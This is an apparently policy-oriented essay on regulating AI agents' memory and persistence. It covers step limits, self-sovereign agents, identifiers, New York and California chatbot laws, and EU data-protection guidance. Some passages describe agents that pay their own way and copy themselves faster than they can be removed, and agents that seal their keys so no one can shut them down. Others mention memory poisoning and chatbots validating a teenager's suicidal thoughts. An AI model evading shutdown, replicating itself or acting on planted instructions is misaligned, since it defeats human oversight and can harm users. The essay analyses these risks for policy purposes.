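Another option is to allow an agent unlimited persistence for a while and then make it stop. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, explained this idea in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (2024), a podcast interview. He worries about agents that people start and then forget. Somebody could pay for ten years of computing in advance, or put $500 towards making another person miserable online, and the agent would keep running even if they lost interest or disappeared.

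Zittrain borrows his solution from the internet, where routers pass packets of data from one to the next. A misconfigured route could send a packet in circles forever, so each packet carries a "time to live", which limits how many times routers can forward it. Similarly, an agent would stop after a certain number of steps until a human restarted it. Some kinds of agent could be allowed more steps than others. The limit would be visible, so a website's operator might question what an agent labelled for a million steps was doing.

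Despite its name, Zittrain's limit counts steps rather than hours, so how long an agent can run depends on how quickly it uses them. An agent that checks a price every hour and uses 20 steps each time would use 480 a day and reach a limit of 10,000 in about three weeks. A busy programming agent might reach it in a day. Counting steps measures how much an agent does, which seems a better measure of risk than hours, but an agent that rarely acts could stay active for years under a low limit. A law could limit both steps and hours, and stop the agent at whichever limit it reached first.

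The comparison with packets is weakest on enforcement. Routers count a packet's hops and discard it when it reaches the limit. An agent's steps may pass through a model provider, a cloud host and dozens of websites, none of which sees all of them. The agent might also hand work to other agents, each with a fresh allowance, unless the law made them share one. A human would have to approve the restart, but Zittrain complains in the same interview that people click through permission requests without reading them, and they could easily do the same with a monthly request to keep an agent running.

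A step limit would not replace a retention limit, since an agent that keeps its notes can resume its old plan once someone restarts it. The main advantage of a step limit is that it works by default, while a shutdown power needs someone to notice the problem and act. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 and named the OpenAI incident as an example. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

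### Agents that pay their own way

All of these limits assume that some person or company can stop the agent. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine what happens when nobody can. Their group includes Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and they define a self-sovereign agent by four features:

- **Operational independence:** it works without real-time human oversight.
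- **Resource autonomy:** it earns, manages and spends enough to keep itself going.
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between computer systems, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

"Persistence" here concerns where the agent runs, and has little to do with how long it remembers. Qu and colleagues set out two thresholds. An agent can fund itself when its expected revenue at least covers its costs:

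E[R] ≥ model use + tools + servers + payment fees + failed attempts

If an agent earned $50 a day from small programming jobs and spent $30 on the model, $5 on tools, $8 on servers, $1 on fees and $4 on failed attempts, it would have $2 left over. At this stage a single host could still shut it down. The second threshold comes when the agent creates working copies faster than others can remove them. With three new copies and two removals a week, the number of copies would grow by one a week.

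A new copy receives memory, cryptographic keys and operating policies. It might lose track of customers and half-finished jobs if it had no memory, but it couldn't spend the money at all without the keys. A rule about credentials would therefore restrict this kind of agent more than a rule about memory.

Qu and colleagues say that fully self-sovereign agents do not yet exist, but partial versions do. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and produce successor agents. Qu and colleagues consider most such projects fragile because they depend on a single source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies. They also cite agents' 2.5% success rate on freelance projects, but that figure is from 2025 and is a poor guide to what current models could earn.

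They doubt that legal liability would prevent these agents, because it works best against an owner whom a court can find. Someone who releases an agent as an experiment or out of malice may not care about the law, or may have vanished by the time the agent does harm. They put more hope in changing the agent's surroundings, for instance by watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power and requiring proof of a human at sensitive points. Courts could also freeze an agent's funds, though this is hard when the money is in a wallet that only the agent controls.

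### Identifiers in place of a ban

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, goes further in his newsletter Hyperdimensional and calls self-sovereign agents inevitable. He notes that the agents in the OpenAI incident were not self-sovereign, because their weights never left OpenAI's computers and someone could have shut them down. He expects later agents to have no single point at which they can be shut down, and he thinks a complete ban on self-sovereign agents would make matters worse.

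Ball argues that an agent without an owner has to earn money, because running a capable model costs money. Competition would drive down the price of ordinary online work, while crime can pay well. If the law barred every self-sovereign agent from legitimate business, those that might have worked lawfully could earn money only through crime. Ball compares this to the War on Drugs, which he thinks worsened many of the harms it was meant to reduce.

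The comparison holds best for agents that have already been released and respond to incentives roughly as people do. It is weaker against a ban on releasing them, because that ban would act on developers, who have plenty of other ways to make a living. Ball replies that some people intend to release such agents whatever the law says, and he reports having met a few. Even if he is right about them, his argument doesn't apply to a retention limit on ordinary assistants, because a company that has to delete a customer's travel plans after 90 days can still do business legally.

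Instead of a ban, Ball wants agents to have lasting, unique identifiers, like Social Security numbers. Other parties to a transaction could see that an agent belonged to a particular person, and linking an agent to a person would be compulsory in many cases. Agents with no owner would also have identifiers, so that businesses could refuse to deal with any that committed crimes and authorities could freeze their assets. Ball would keep anonymous speech for humans, but not anonymous access to large amounts of computing. Zittrain proposes a milder version, which he compares to a licence plate that lets the authorities trace a car without revealing the driver to every passer-by. To encourage people to label their agents, he suggests capping the liability of those who do.

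Somebody would have to decide what the identifier attaches to. It could follow one running copy of an agent, but the agent could then escape a bad record by copying itself. Attaching the identifier to the whole model family instead would make crimes by some copies count against all of them. Ball suggests this collective punishment could give AI agents that help build later models a reason to make those models behave. It would also penalise many agents that had done nothing wrong.

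An identifier doesn't guarantee that anyone is accountable, either. *NostrAgent* (2026) describes a design in which a human operator controls an agent's identity, and can replace its keys, without any registration authority. Websites could recognise the agent across visits, but no regulator could withdraw its identity. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes agents that seal their own keys inside protected hardware, so that even the person who deployed them can't extract the keys or sign in their place. For Ball's system to work, cloud hosts and payment companies would have to refuse agents whose identifiers don't lead to a responsible person or to assets a court can reach.

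Most agents do have an owner, and an identifier could still link a purchase to the person who authorised it long after it was deleted from the agent's memory.

### Would forced forgetting wrong an AI?

If an AI system had interests of its own, deleting its memory might harm it. Amnesia is a serious loss for a person because plans and relationships depend on memory. Whether an AI could suffer a similar loss depends partly on what we count as the AI. If it is the model's weights, deleting a user's notes leaves it unchanged, because the weights never contained them. If it is a persona built up over years of notes, deletion looks more like ending it. If it is a single session, it ends whenever the user closes the chat, so a retention limit changes very little.

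Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that Claude has moral status, but the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 treats the question as deeply uncertain. The constitution encourages Claude to consider afresh what memory and continuity mean for an entity like itself, without assuming its case mirrors a human's. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, the company promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. The promise to keep weights doesn't cover the notes an agent keeps about a user's project, so a retention limit on those notes would not conflict with it.

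Bengio and colleagues worry about people's sympathy for AI. People readily see consciousness in machines, and some might give an AI a goal of self-preservation to make it seem more human. That is a reason for developers to design agents carefully, but it doesn't answer the objection, since an AI could turn out to have interests even if most people's sympathy was misplaced.

DeChant's principle that memories should be detachable allows a partial compromise. A law could require companies to move old memories out of an agent's reach without destroying them. This would protect against an agent that misuses those memories, and they could be restored later. But it would not help a patient or customer who wants their details erased. That person's interest in erasure is much better established than the agent's interest in remembering, and should take priority where the two conflict.

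## Which chatbot laws already restrict memory?

New York and California have both passed laws that restrict how a chatbot can use what a child told it in earlier conversations. New York's rule takes effect on 1 January 2027 and California's on 1 July 2027, so nobody knows yet how well either works. Neither law limits how long companies can store children's conversations, and California's will require them to keep some for at least three years. California's bill once included a 48-hour deletion rule, but legislators dropped it before passing the bill.

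Legislators wrote these rules with companion chatbots in mind, which people talk to much as they would to a friend. The rules still matter for agents because they treat memory itself as a safety problem, whereas the storage limits in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, mainly protect privacy.

### Memory as part of the definition

Earlier laws in both states define the systems they cover partly by their use of memory. New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025 and requires companies to notify users and maintain safeguards. *Section 1700* (2025), published by the New York State Senate, defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

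A system has to do all three, so a company could avoid the law by making its chatbot stateless. A romantic chatbot that forgot everything at the end of each evening would not count as an AI companion, even if it was manipulative during the evening. This gives companies some incentive to drop memory, but they could also avoid the law by stopping the unprompted questions, which might cost them less. The definition doesn't limit what a qualifying chatbot can remember. It also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, which would leave out a programming agent such as Claude Code no matter how much it stored.

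California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, doesn't restrict memory either. It requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, including by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". This definition depends on what a system is capable of, while New York's depends on what it is designed to do. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect California's law to cover some general-purpose chatbots that can recall past interactions, as well as apps sold as companions. The definition doesn't mention stored information, so it is arguable whether it covers a chatbot that has a strong persona but keeps nothing between conversations. A lonely user might still feel that they were continuing a relationship with a character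 who greeted them the same way every night.

### New York's twelve-hour rule

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second chatbot law on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The signed version is Senate Bill 9051B (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, whether or not it has a memory, and bans companies from offering minors twelve "unsafe" features.

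One of the twelve restricts memory. Under *S. 9051--B* (2026), the New York State Senate's text of the bill, a chatbot may not use information about a minor's health or well-being, or "matters personal to the user", if it acquired that information from the user "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session".

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot at 8am that she is nervous about an exam. Once she closes the session, the chatbot can't use the remark, even if she opens a new session five minutes later. If she keeps the same session open, the chatbot can't use the remark at 8.30pm, because more than twelve hours have passed. The twelve-hour limit therefore matters only in sessions longer than that, and for most children the rule amounts to a ban on carrying personal information from one session to the next.

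The time limit could still be useful because the bill does not define a session. Some apps show a user's whole history with a character as one continuous conversation. A company might claim that a six-month conversation was a single session, but it would still have to stop the chatbot from using the user's personal remarks after twelve hours.

The rule limits retrieval, not storage. The bill's text does not ban platforms from retaining minors' data, although Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported that it would. The only information companies must routinely delete is what they collect to check a user's age. A company could keep the girl's remark about her exam for years, provided the chatbot didn't use it.

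Other parts of the wording are unclear. The rule covers information acquired "from the user", so it may not cover what a chatbot learns about a child from a parent, a school or a connected email account. It applies to features that use the information during a conversation, and does not clearly stop a company from using that information to train a later model. The law does not define "matters personal to the user", which could cover anything from a family argument to a favourite football team. The state attorney general can issue regulations under the law and may have to settle some of these points.

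The restrictions also affect adults, because a company can offer the twelve features only after it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. An adult who hasn't been through an age check gets the same restricted chatbot as a child. The exemption for efficiency, research and technical tools is also narrower than in the 2025 law. It applies only to systems that cannot respond on other subjects, and most general-purpose assistants and agents can. A business's internal tools are exempt, but an agent that someone uses at home to manage email and appointments could fall under the twelve-hour rule.

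The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. That remedy may not apply to misuse of memory, because the twelve-hour rule prohibits using old information, not collecting it. A company could argue that it obtained the girl's remark lawfully and only used it unlawfully later.

### California's 48-hour rule and what replaced it

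California's bill SB 1119 is popularly called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood on 25 June. Under that version, chatbots would have started in "ephemeral mode" for every child, and the company would have had to permanently delete conversations, logs and personal details from its systems within 48 hours. A parent could have chosen to allow "persistent conversational memory", defined as the use of information from earlier conversations in later ones. The committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) shows that a parallel bill defined both terms the same way in April.

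The 48-hour rule would have been a full retention limit, since it applied to the company's own copies as well as to what the chatbot could read. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), does not include it. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the Senate passed that version by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

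The enacted law still requires companies to turn off persistent conversational memory for children by default, and only a parent with a linked account can turn it on. The definition of that memory now excludes information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user, apply the user's preferences or maintain a device's configuration. A company can avoid checking ages if it gives everyone the children's protections, but it must then leave memory off for each user until it knows that user is an adult.

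The rules are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can reopen an old conversation, as long as the company doesn't use stored conversations to build "durable profiles" of them. *Recalling Too Well* found extra sycophancy with extracted memories, which gives some support for treating profiles differently from saved conversations.

The law also seems to let companies turn memory on by default for this age group if they have controls to stop it from weakening the chatbot's safety measures. For example, a company might prevent the chatbot from recalling or continuing earlier conversations on high-risk subjects. But the same passage begins by requiring companies to disable memory for every child, so a court may have to decide how the two instructions fit together.

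The law also requires a company to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, or if it has warned a parent of an imminent threat. The abandoned 48-hour rule would have made this difficult, because a family might not realise for weeks that a chatbot was involved.

The two states' laws would treat the same 15-year-old quite differently:

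| Situation | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot brings up her exam nerves in a new session | Prohibited | Allowed only if a parent has turned memory on |
| It keeps using short sentences because she said last week that she is dyslexic | Probably prohibited, as this is health information | Allowed as a user preference |
| It takes into account a remark about self-harm from yesterday | Prohibited, with no exception for safety | Allowed if necessary for her safety |
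| The company keeps an ordinary transcript for a month | Allowed | Allowed |
| A parent agrees to let the chatbot remember her | Makes no difference | Turns memory on |

The third row shows the most serious weakness in New York's rule. A child might say one evening that she wants to hurt herself and ask the next day how many painkillers are safe to take. Read literally, the law stops the chatbot from connecting the two. A company might run a separate safety system that reads the earlier conversation without passing anything to the chatbot, but the law does not make clear whether that is a prohibited use. California's exception for safety is better, although a company could apply it too broadly if nobody checked which memories were necessary.

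### How memory could harm a child

One of the two main worries among supporters of these laws is attachment. A chatbot that asks how yesterday's exam went can seem to know and care about a child, and the child may come to prefer it to people who are busier and less agreeable. In its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group that backed the New York bill, lists personification, emotional engagement and the use of a child's data as ways chatbots simulate companionship.

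The other worry is that memory reinforces distress. If a child says that nobody likes her, a sycophantic chatbot may agree. If it has memory, it can treat the belief as an established fact in the next conversation and strengthen it again. The California committee quotes researchers at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London who call such a loop an "echo chamber of one" and warn that greater personalisation could make it worse.

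Both theories are plausible, but the committee's evidence is mostly about chatbots in general. The committee cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. The study also found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people less willing to repair a conflict, so some of the harm doesn't require memory. One of the deaths on the committee's list followed a four-hour conversation, which neither New York's rule nor the 48-hour deletion rule would have interrupted. The case for restricting memory is stronger where the harm builds over months, as Adam Raine's family says it did.

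Researchers could study the effect of memory by comparing teenagers who use the same chatbot with memory on and off, measuring how attached they become and how the chatbot responds when they are upset. California's law could allow a similar comparison if some parents turn memory on and others leave it off. That comparison would be imperfect because parents who change the setting may differ from those who don't.

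### Lawsuits over memory as a design defect

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In their complaint, they describe persistent memory as part of a defective design. They allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence through features including a memory that stored intimate details about users, human-like mannerisms and sycophancy. According to the California committee, ChatGPT allegedly validated Adam's suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help.

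The complaint describes memory as one of several features that worked together, so a verdict for the family would not necessarily mean that a chatbot with memory is defective. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. If that is right, the company had the information it needed to step in, and part of the problem was its response, which erasing the conversations sooner would not have improved.

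After the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to a teenager's and turn off features including memory. Memory stays on unless a parent knows about it and disables it. California reverses this default, which is likely to matter because many parents will never open the settings.

An earlier case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after developing a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claim. The judge rejected this defence and let the case proceed under product liability law, which holds companies responsible for defective products. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

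It is unsettled whether these laws are constitutional. The committee's staff argue that governments can restrict AI output when no human chose what it would say, but acknowledge that courts are only beginning to deal with the issue. A rule about memory may be easier to defend than a ban on flattery, because it restricts the information a chatbot can use, not the opinions it can express. New York's rule is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than California's because it singles out information by subject.

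### What opponents say

Some of the strongest objections concern how many systems these rules cover. The Business Council, a business group, called New York's twelve-hour limit "arbitrary" in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* and said it would interfere with customer service, account preferences and accessibility features. The memo addressed an earlier version of the bill. Legislators later dropped two of the provisions the group opposed, a ban on chatbots saying "I" and a right for individuals to sue. The signed law exempts customer service chatbots that can't discuss anything else.

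The accessibility objection still has merit. A child with dyslexia, poor eyesight or a speech impairment may have to explain the condition in every session, because the explanation is health information. The law could fix this by exempting preferences the user has asked the system to keep, as California's does. The objection that the limit is arbitrary is weaker, because any fixed period is somewhat arbitrary and the twelve hours have little effect compared with the ban on using earlier sessions.

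TechNet, a technology trade association, made a similar complaint about California's 48-hour rule. Because SB 243's definition includes general-purpose assistants, the rule would have applied to a 17-year-old using one for schoolwork as well as to a 12-year-old confiding in a companion chatbot. A student who spends three weeks on an essay has good reason to want the assistant to remember the outline. The final law treats 16- and 17-year-olds less strictly and makes an exception for preferences in educational settings, which largely answers this objection.

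OpenAI supported the final bill but defended memory as a safety feature. In a letter to Newsom dated 28 August 2026, it wrote that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently, recognise "concerning patterns" and support learning over time. The argument makes sense in principle, since a sad remark that may mean little once is a warning when repeated every night for two weeks. But the letter contains no figures showing that ChatGPT responds better to teenagers in distress when it has memory, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping the feature. A company could also look for patterns in its logs without letting the chatbot use them to build a relationship.

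It isn't clear whether the 48-hour rule disappeared because of these objections. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that legislators amended the bill on the Friday before it passed, and that one change narrowed when families could sue. The article does not mention memory among the changes.

### China's proposed rules

China has relied more on deletion. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, companies would have to let users delete their chat history and let guardians request the deletion of a child's. Companies would need a user's separate consent before training models on that user's conversations. The draft did not limit how long companies could store conversations or prevent a chatbot from using old ones.

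A right to delete works only if somebody uses it, and a teenager who has become attached to a companion chatbot may be the least likely person to erase its memory. A guardian may not know the conversations exist. The consent requirement for training does address a gap in New York's rule, because a company can't easily remove a conversation from a model trained on it.

### Which parts would work for agents

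Some of these rules make sense only because the user is a child. Adults can usually decide for themselves whether to let a chatbot remember their private life, and age checks don't stop an agent from leaking a password. The concern that users will become attached to a chatbot has little to do with a program that repairs code overnight. A company's IT administrator could decide whether an agent has memory, as a parent does for a child, but may care more about getting the work done than about protecting the user.

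California's condition for giving memory to older teenagers would be easier to apply to AI agents. A company can offer memory if it can stop the memory from degrading safety measures, which is a concern with any agent. California requires "effective guardrails" but doesn't specify a test, so a legislator who borrowed the condition would have to add one. Regulators could use Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method of repeating the same test questions at different memory sizes. The law might then allow persistent memory only if an agent's violation rate stayed below a set level as its memory filled up.

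New York's rule fits agents poorly, though its broad definition may cover some of them. It restricts personal information that comes from the user, but agents get much of what they store from emails, websites and other people's files. The rule would not cover an instruction planted on a web page, a saved credential or an old approval to spend money. The line between sessions is also less meaningful for an agent that starts up every hour or runs continuously.

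Exemptions narrow both laws further. California excludes chatbots that an employer provides only to its own staff, and New York excludes businesses' internal tools. These exemptions are reasonable in laws about children and companionship, but they exclude many of the agents that can access company files, customer records and payment systems.

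## What does data protection law require of agent memory?

Data protection law in Europe already covers the workplace agents that New York and California leave out of their chatbot laws. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, lets an organisation store information about people only for a stated purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. It has no rules specific to AI agents and sets no fixed time limit on their memory. In 2026, authorities in Spain and France published advice on applying it to agents, and some of their suggestions would make agents safer as well as more private. But the GDPR protects the people whom stored information describes, so it doesn't apply to a dangerous note in an agent's memory that describes nobody.

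### One email in an assistant's memory

Suppose Nadia runs a small catering company in Lyon and gives an AI assistant access to her work email. Tom, a client, writes that he needs to move a menu tasting from 3 June to 17 June because he is having knee surgery. The assistant changes the calendar and saves a note: "Tom, knee surgery early June, tasting now 17 June."

The note is personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The GDPR counts collecting, storing, retrieving and erasing the note as processing, so the law applies from when the assistant writes it until the last copy is gone. Nadia's company is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. The firm that supplies the assistant is probably a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, but it would become a controller if it used Tom's email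 for its own purposes, such as training a model.

The company needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases for the processing. These include consent, a contract with the person, and legitimate interests that the person's interests don't override. Nadia's company can probably rely on its contract with Tom to move the tasting. It can't rely on the "allow" button Nadia clicked when she connected her mailbox, because consent has to come from the person the data is about. Processing the information about the surgery is harder to justify, because the law prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as Tom's explicit consent.

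Four of the GDPR's principles then limit what the assistant can do with the note:

- **Purpose limitation:** Tom mentioned his surgery to move an appointment. If the assistant brings it up in August while chasing Tom's colleague for an unpaid bill, it is using the information for something else. To reuse data for a new purpose without consent, a company generally has to weigh how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and what the reuse could do to the person. This reuse would almost certainly fail.
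- **Data minimisation:** The company may process only what the purpose requires. "Tasting now 17 June" would have been enough.
- **Accuracy:** If Tom's tasting moves again, the company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase the old date without delay.
- **Storage limitation:** The company may keep the note in a form that identifies Tom for no longer than it needs to. After 17 June it has no obvious reason to keep the note at all, although tax law may oblige it to keep his invoice for years.

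Purpose limitation is most relevant to temporal memory contamination, because it restricts reusing data in a new setting. Storage limitation is closer to a retention limit, but the company chooses the period and must be able to justify it. The justification is easy to check if the stated purpose is a single tasting, but much harder if it is "personalised service for returning clients". The company could then argue for keeping Tom's preferences for as long as he might book again.

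Tom also has a right to erasure, so he can ask the company to delete his data if, for example, the company no longer needs it or he withdraws the consent it relied on. The company can refuse to delete the invoice. To delete everything else, it has to find the original email, the assistant's note, the entry in the search index, any summary that mentions him and any copy another agent has made.

Tom can't ask for any of this if he doesn't know the assistant exists. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies in the EU, raised this problem on 4 December. Its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) warns that people who write to somebody with an agent probably don't know that it may read their messages. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar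 tools could reach. The regulator told them that this would breach the GDPR, and they promised not to do it.

The promise rules out one way that information about Tom's surgery could end up in a model's weights. But the statement covers only training. The Data Protection Commission is still assessing other problems with agents, so its position on the note in Nadia's assistant remains open.

Nadia would have fewer duties if she had connected her private mailbox, because the GDPR exempts people who process data for purely personal or household reasons. It still applies to companies that provide the means for such processing, which would include a firm that stores a user's memories on its own servers. It is less clear whom the law would hold responsible when someone downloads OpenClaw, runs it at home and keeps all its notes on their own disk.

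### France: small, separate memories that expire

The French advice appears in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*. CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, published the note in July 2026 with the CNIL, the country's data protection authority. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes the note as exploratory and points out that it is not binding.

The CNIL and CIANum note that an agent system often has many memories. A central agent hands work to specialised agents, each with its own context window and persistent memory, and some also share a memory. This makes every data protection principle harder to apply. If a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder they share with the system, they can't easily tell whether its contents remain in a memory that an agent could use later. The memories can also contradict each other. For example, Nadia's calendar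 agent might have recorded that Tom's tasting has moved while her purchasing agent still orders fish for 3 June.

Erasure is similarly difficult because a person may not know which agent collected a piece of information, where the system keeps it, whether another service received a copy or which company to ask.

The two bodies propose giving each agent its own isolated memory, with no automatic access to what the others store. Memories could have a size limit, and entries could expire after a set time or be replaced by newer ones. The system could also open a separate session for each purpose, so that what an agent learns while planning Tom's party would not be available when it helps Nadia hire a cook.

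The size limit has the best support from the safety evidence. A small store in which new entries push out old ones resembles the recent-messages design, whose violation rate stayed flat in tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues. The CNIL and CIANum recommend a size limit for a different reason, to prevent excessive retention and keep information current, and they don't suggest a size. But if a client tells a caterer in January about a guest's nut allergy, forty later emails about napkins could push it out of the agent's memory before the party.

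Isolating memory by agent or by purpose would not have stopped the medical assistant from giving Patient B details from Patient A's records, because it was one agent doing one job, answering patients. Isolation also conflicts somewhat with another of the note's suggestions, a mechanism that checks whether the agents' memories agree, because that mechanism has to read all of them. It would be safer if it could only flag mismatches and could not copy text from one memory to another.

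Other proposals concern control over what the agents do. Users would be able to see which data, agents and outside services each task involved, and in what order. A person would approve critical actions, and the user would have an emergency stop. The CNIL and CIANum admit that all these ideas have yet to be shown to work as the technology changes.

### Spain: a memory for each case

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, had already published more detailed guidance in February. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a newsletter for privacy professionals, calls the AEPD the first European authority to publish such elaborate guidance on agents. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office had published a shorter commentary in January.

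The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) advises organisations that process personal data with agents to begin by imagining a person doing the work. If an office assistant booking business trips would read the same calendar and contact the same hotels as the agent, the basic legal analysis is the same for both. The organisation can then look at what the agent changes, and memory is one of the main differences.

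The AEPD sorts an agent's working memory by whether it is relevant to the whole organisation, one type of processing, one case or one user. An organisation can keep everything in a single store and let the agent decide what to use, or it can divide the store at every level. In a divided store, every task could read Nadia's cancellation policy, but the assistant would open the part containing Tom's tasting only for Tom's event. The same division would have kept Patient A's records away from Patient B. However, the AEPD lets the organisation decide how much to divide the store.

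Keeping the memory of each case separate makes it harder for an agent to learn from experience. The AEPD discusses an agent that handles complaints and stores old ones to answer new ones better. The organisation has to ask whether the agent needs past customers' personal data for this. Often the agent could keep the solution without the customer's name, although somebody would have to check that the remaining details didn't identify the customer.

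The guidance also recommends strict retention periods that vary by type of data and by system component. Software could remove unused entries and look for stored credentials that the agent no longer needs. For high-risk parts of a task, the organisation could turn persistent memory off altogether, partly to stop malicious instructions from surviving into later work. The AEPD distinguishes this from prompting the model to ignore what it has stored. Shao and colleagues' experiment supports the distinction, because a similar prompt only partly restored an agent's refusals.

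The AEPD's most demanding suggestion for an email assistant is the "rule of 2", which it borrows from computer security. Without human supervision, an agent should never combine all three of the following:

1. It processes material that an outsider could have tampered with.
2. It can reach sensitive information.
3. It takes actions automatically.

An assistant breaks the rule if it reads whatever arrives, has free access to the user's files and sends its own replies, and the AEPD says an organisation should not allow this. The AEPD counts changes to long-term memory as actions, so Nadia's assistant would need her approval before saving anything from a stranger's email, unless it had no access to sensitive information. An agent that saves notes without showing the user, as OpenClaw sometimes does, would break the rule if it also read outside email and private files.

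This would protect against memory poisoning better than an expiry date, because it acts before the planted text enters memory. But a caterer who gets eighty emails a day would soon tire of it and approve notes without reading them, and the AEPD warns about people who trust automated systems too readily.

Neither authority specifies how many days an agent should keep information. Europe-wide guidance is less developed. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, opened a consultation on its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). These cover private organisations that collect data from the internet to train models, not what an assistant saves from an inbox. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, published draft privacy guidelines for systems based on language models in May, but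 the CNIL and CIANum found that the draft did not address some of the problems with agents. The EDPB and the European Commission have also been writing guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the EU's AI Act, which were expected by the end of 2026, according to the French note.

### Should agent memory need consent, as cookies do?

A second EU law may apply when an agent keeps its memory on the user's phone or computer. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires the user's consent to store information on their device or read it from there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service they have explicitly requested. The same rule is behind Europe's cookie banners, which ask for consent to store small files that let a website recognise a visitor later.

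In *Memory as cookies?*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) set out the argument that local AI memory meets the same test, since it is information that the agent stores on the user's device and reads back. Like cookies, it recognises the user, personalises the service, lets the user carry on where they left off and reveals patterns in their behaviour over time. It seems odd for the law to require consent before a website remembers someone's language settings but not before an agent remembers their conversations.

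Unlike the GDPR, the rule protects information on the device whether or not it is personal, which makes it attractive to anyone interested in safety. It would cover the note in the opening example that a programmer's tests need Redis, even though the note describes only software.

The exception could also draw a sensible line, in effect allowing memory on request and requiring consent for anything an agent records unasked. When the programmer asks Claude Code to remember Redis, saving the note is part of the service she requested. If an agent records without being asked that she gets impatient after lunch, its maker would have trouble calling this strictly necessary.

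The comparison with cookies is weaker where no outside company is involved. A cookie lets a website's operator learn something from a visitor's machine, whereas someone who runs both the agent and its model at home would be giving their own software permission to write to their own disk.

Zhang and Zhu also set out the case against treating memory this way. Compliance would be expensive. They cite earlier research that found 22 legal requirements for a valid cookie consent banner, most of which nobody can properly check because of how the web works. Developers would also have to reconcile the cookie rule with the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's product liability rules, while it is still unclear how the AI Act classifies agents.

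Their strongest objection is that companies have a reason to move memories to their own servers if memories on a user's device need cookie-style consent and memories on the servers don't. Users would then lose some privacy, along with the plain files that let them see what an agent has stored. Zhang and Zhu suggest addressing this in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission has proposed to simplify EU digital law. The package contains a narrow exception for services that the user explicitly requests, and they would add a passage confirming that the exception can cover agents' memory.

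Even without these problems, a consent rule would be a poor safety measure, because it would add one decision at the start and the agent could then accumulate notes for years.

### Where privacy and safety part company

By December, Nadia's assistant might have stored all of the following:

| Stored item | Does the GDPR limit it? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's knee surgery | Yes, strictly, as health data | The assistant mentions it to the wrong person |
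| "Quick refunds get good reviews" | No, if it identifies nobody | The assistant gives refunds it shouldn't |
| "Increase bookings by 20% this year" | No | The assistant keeps pushing when the kitchen is already full |
| The login for a shared supplier account | Only if it relates to a person | The assistant can still place orders after Nadia ends the arrangement |
| "Nadia lets me pay invoices under €500" | Yes, but she agreed to it | The assistant pays a forged invoice for €450 |
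| A guest's nut allergy | Yes, strictly, as health data | The assistant forgets it |

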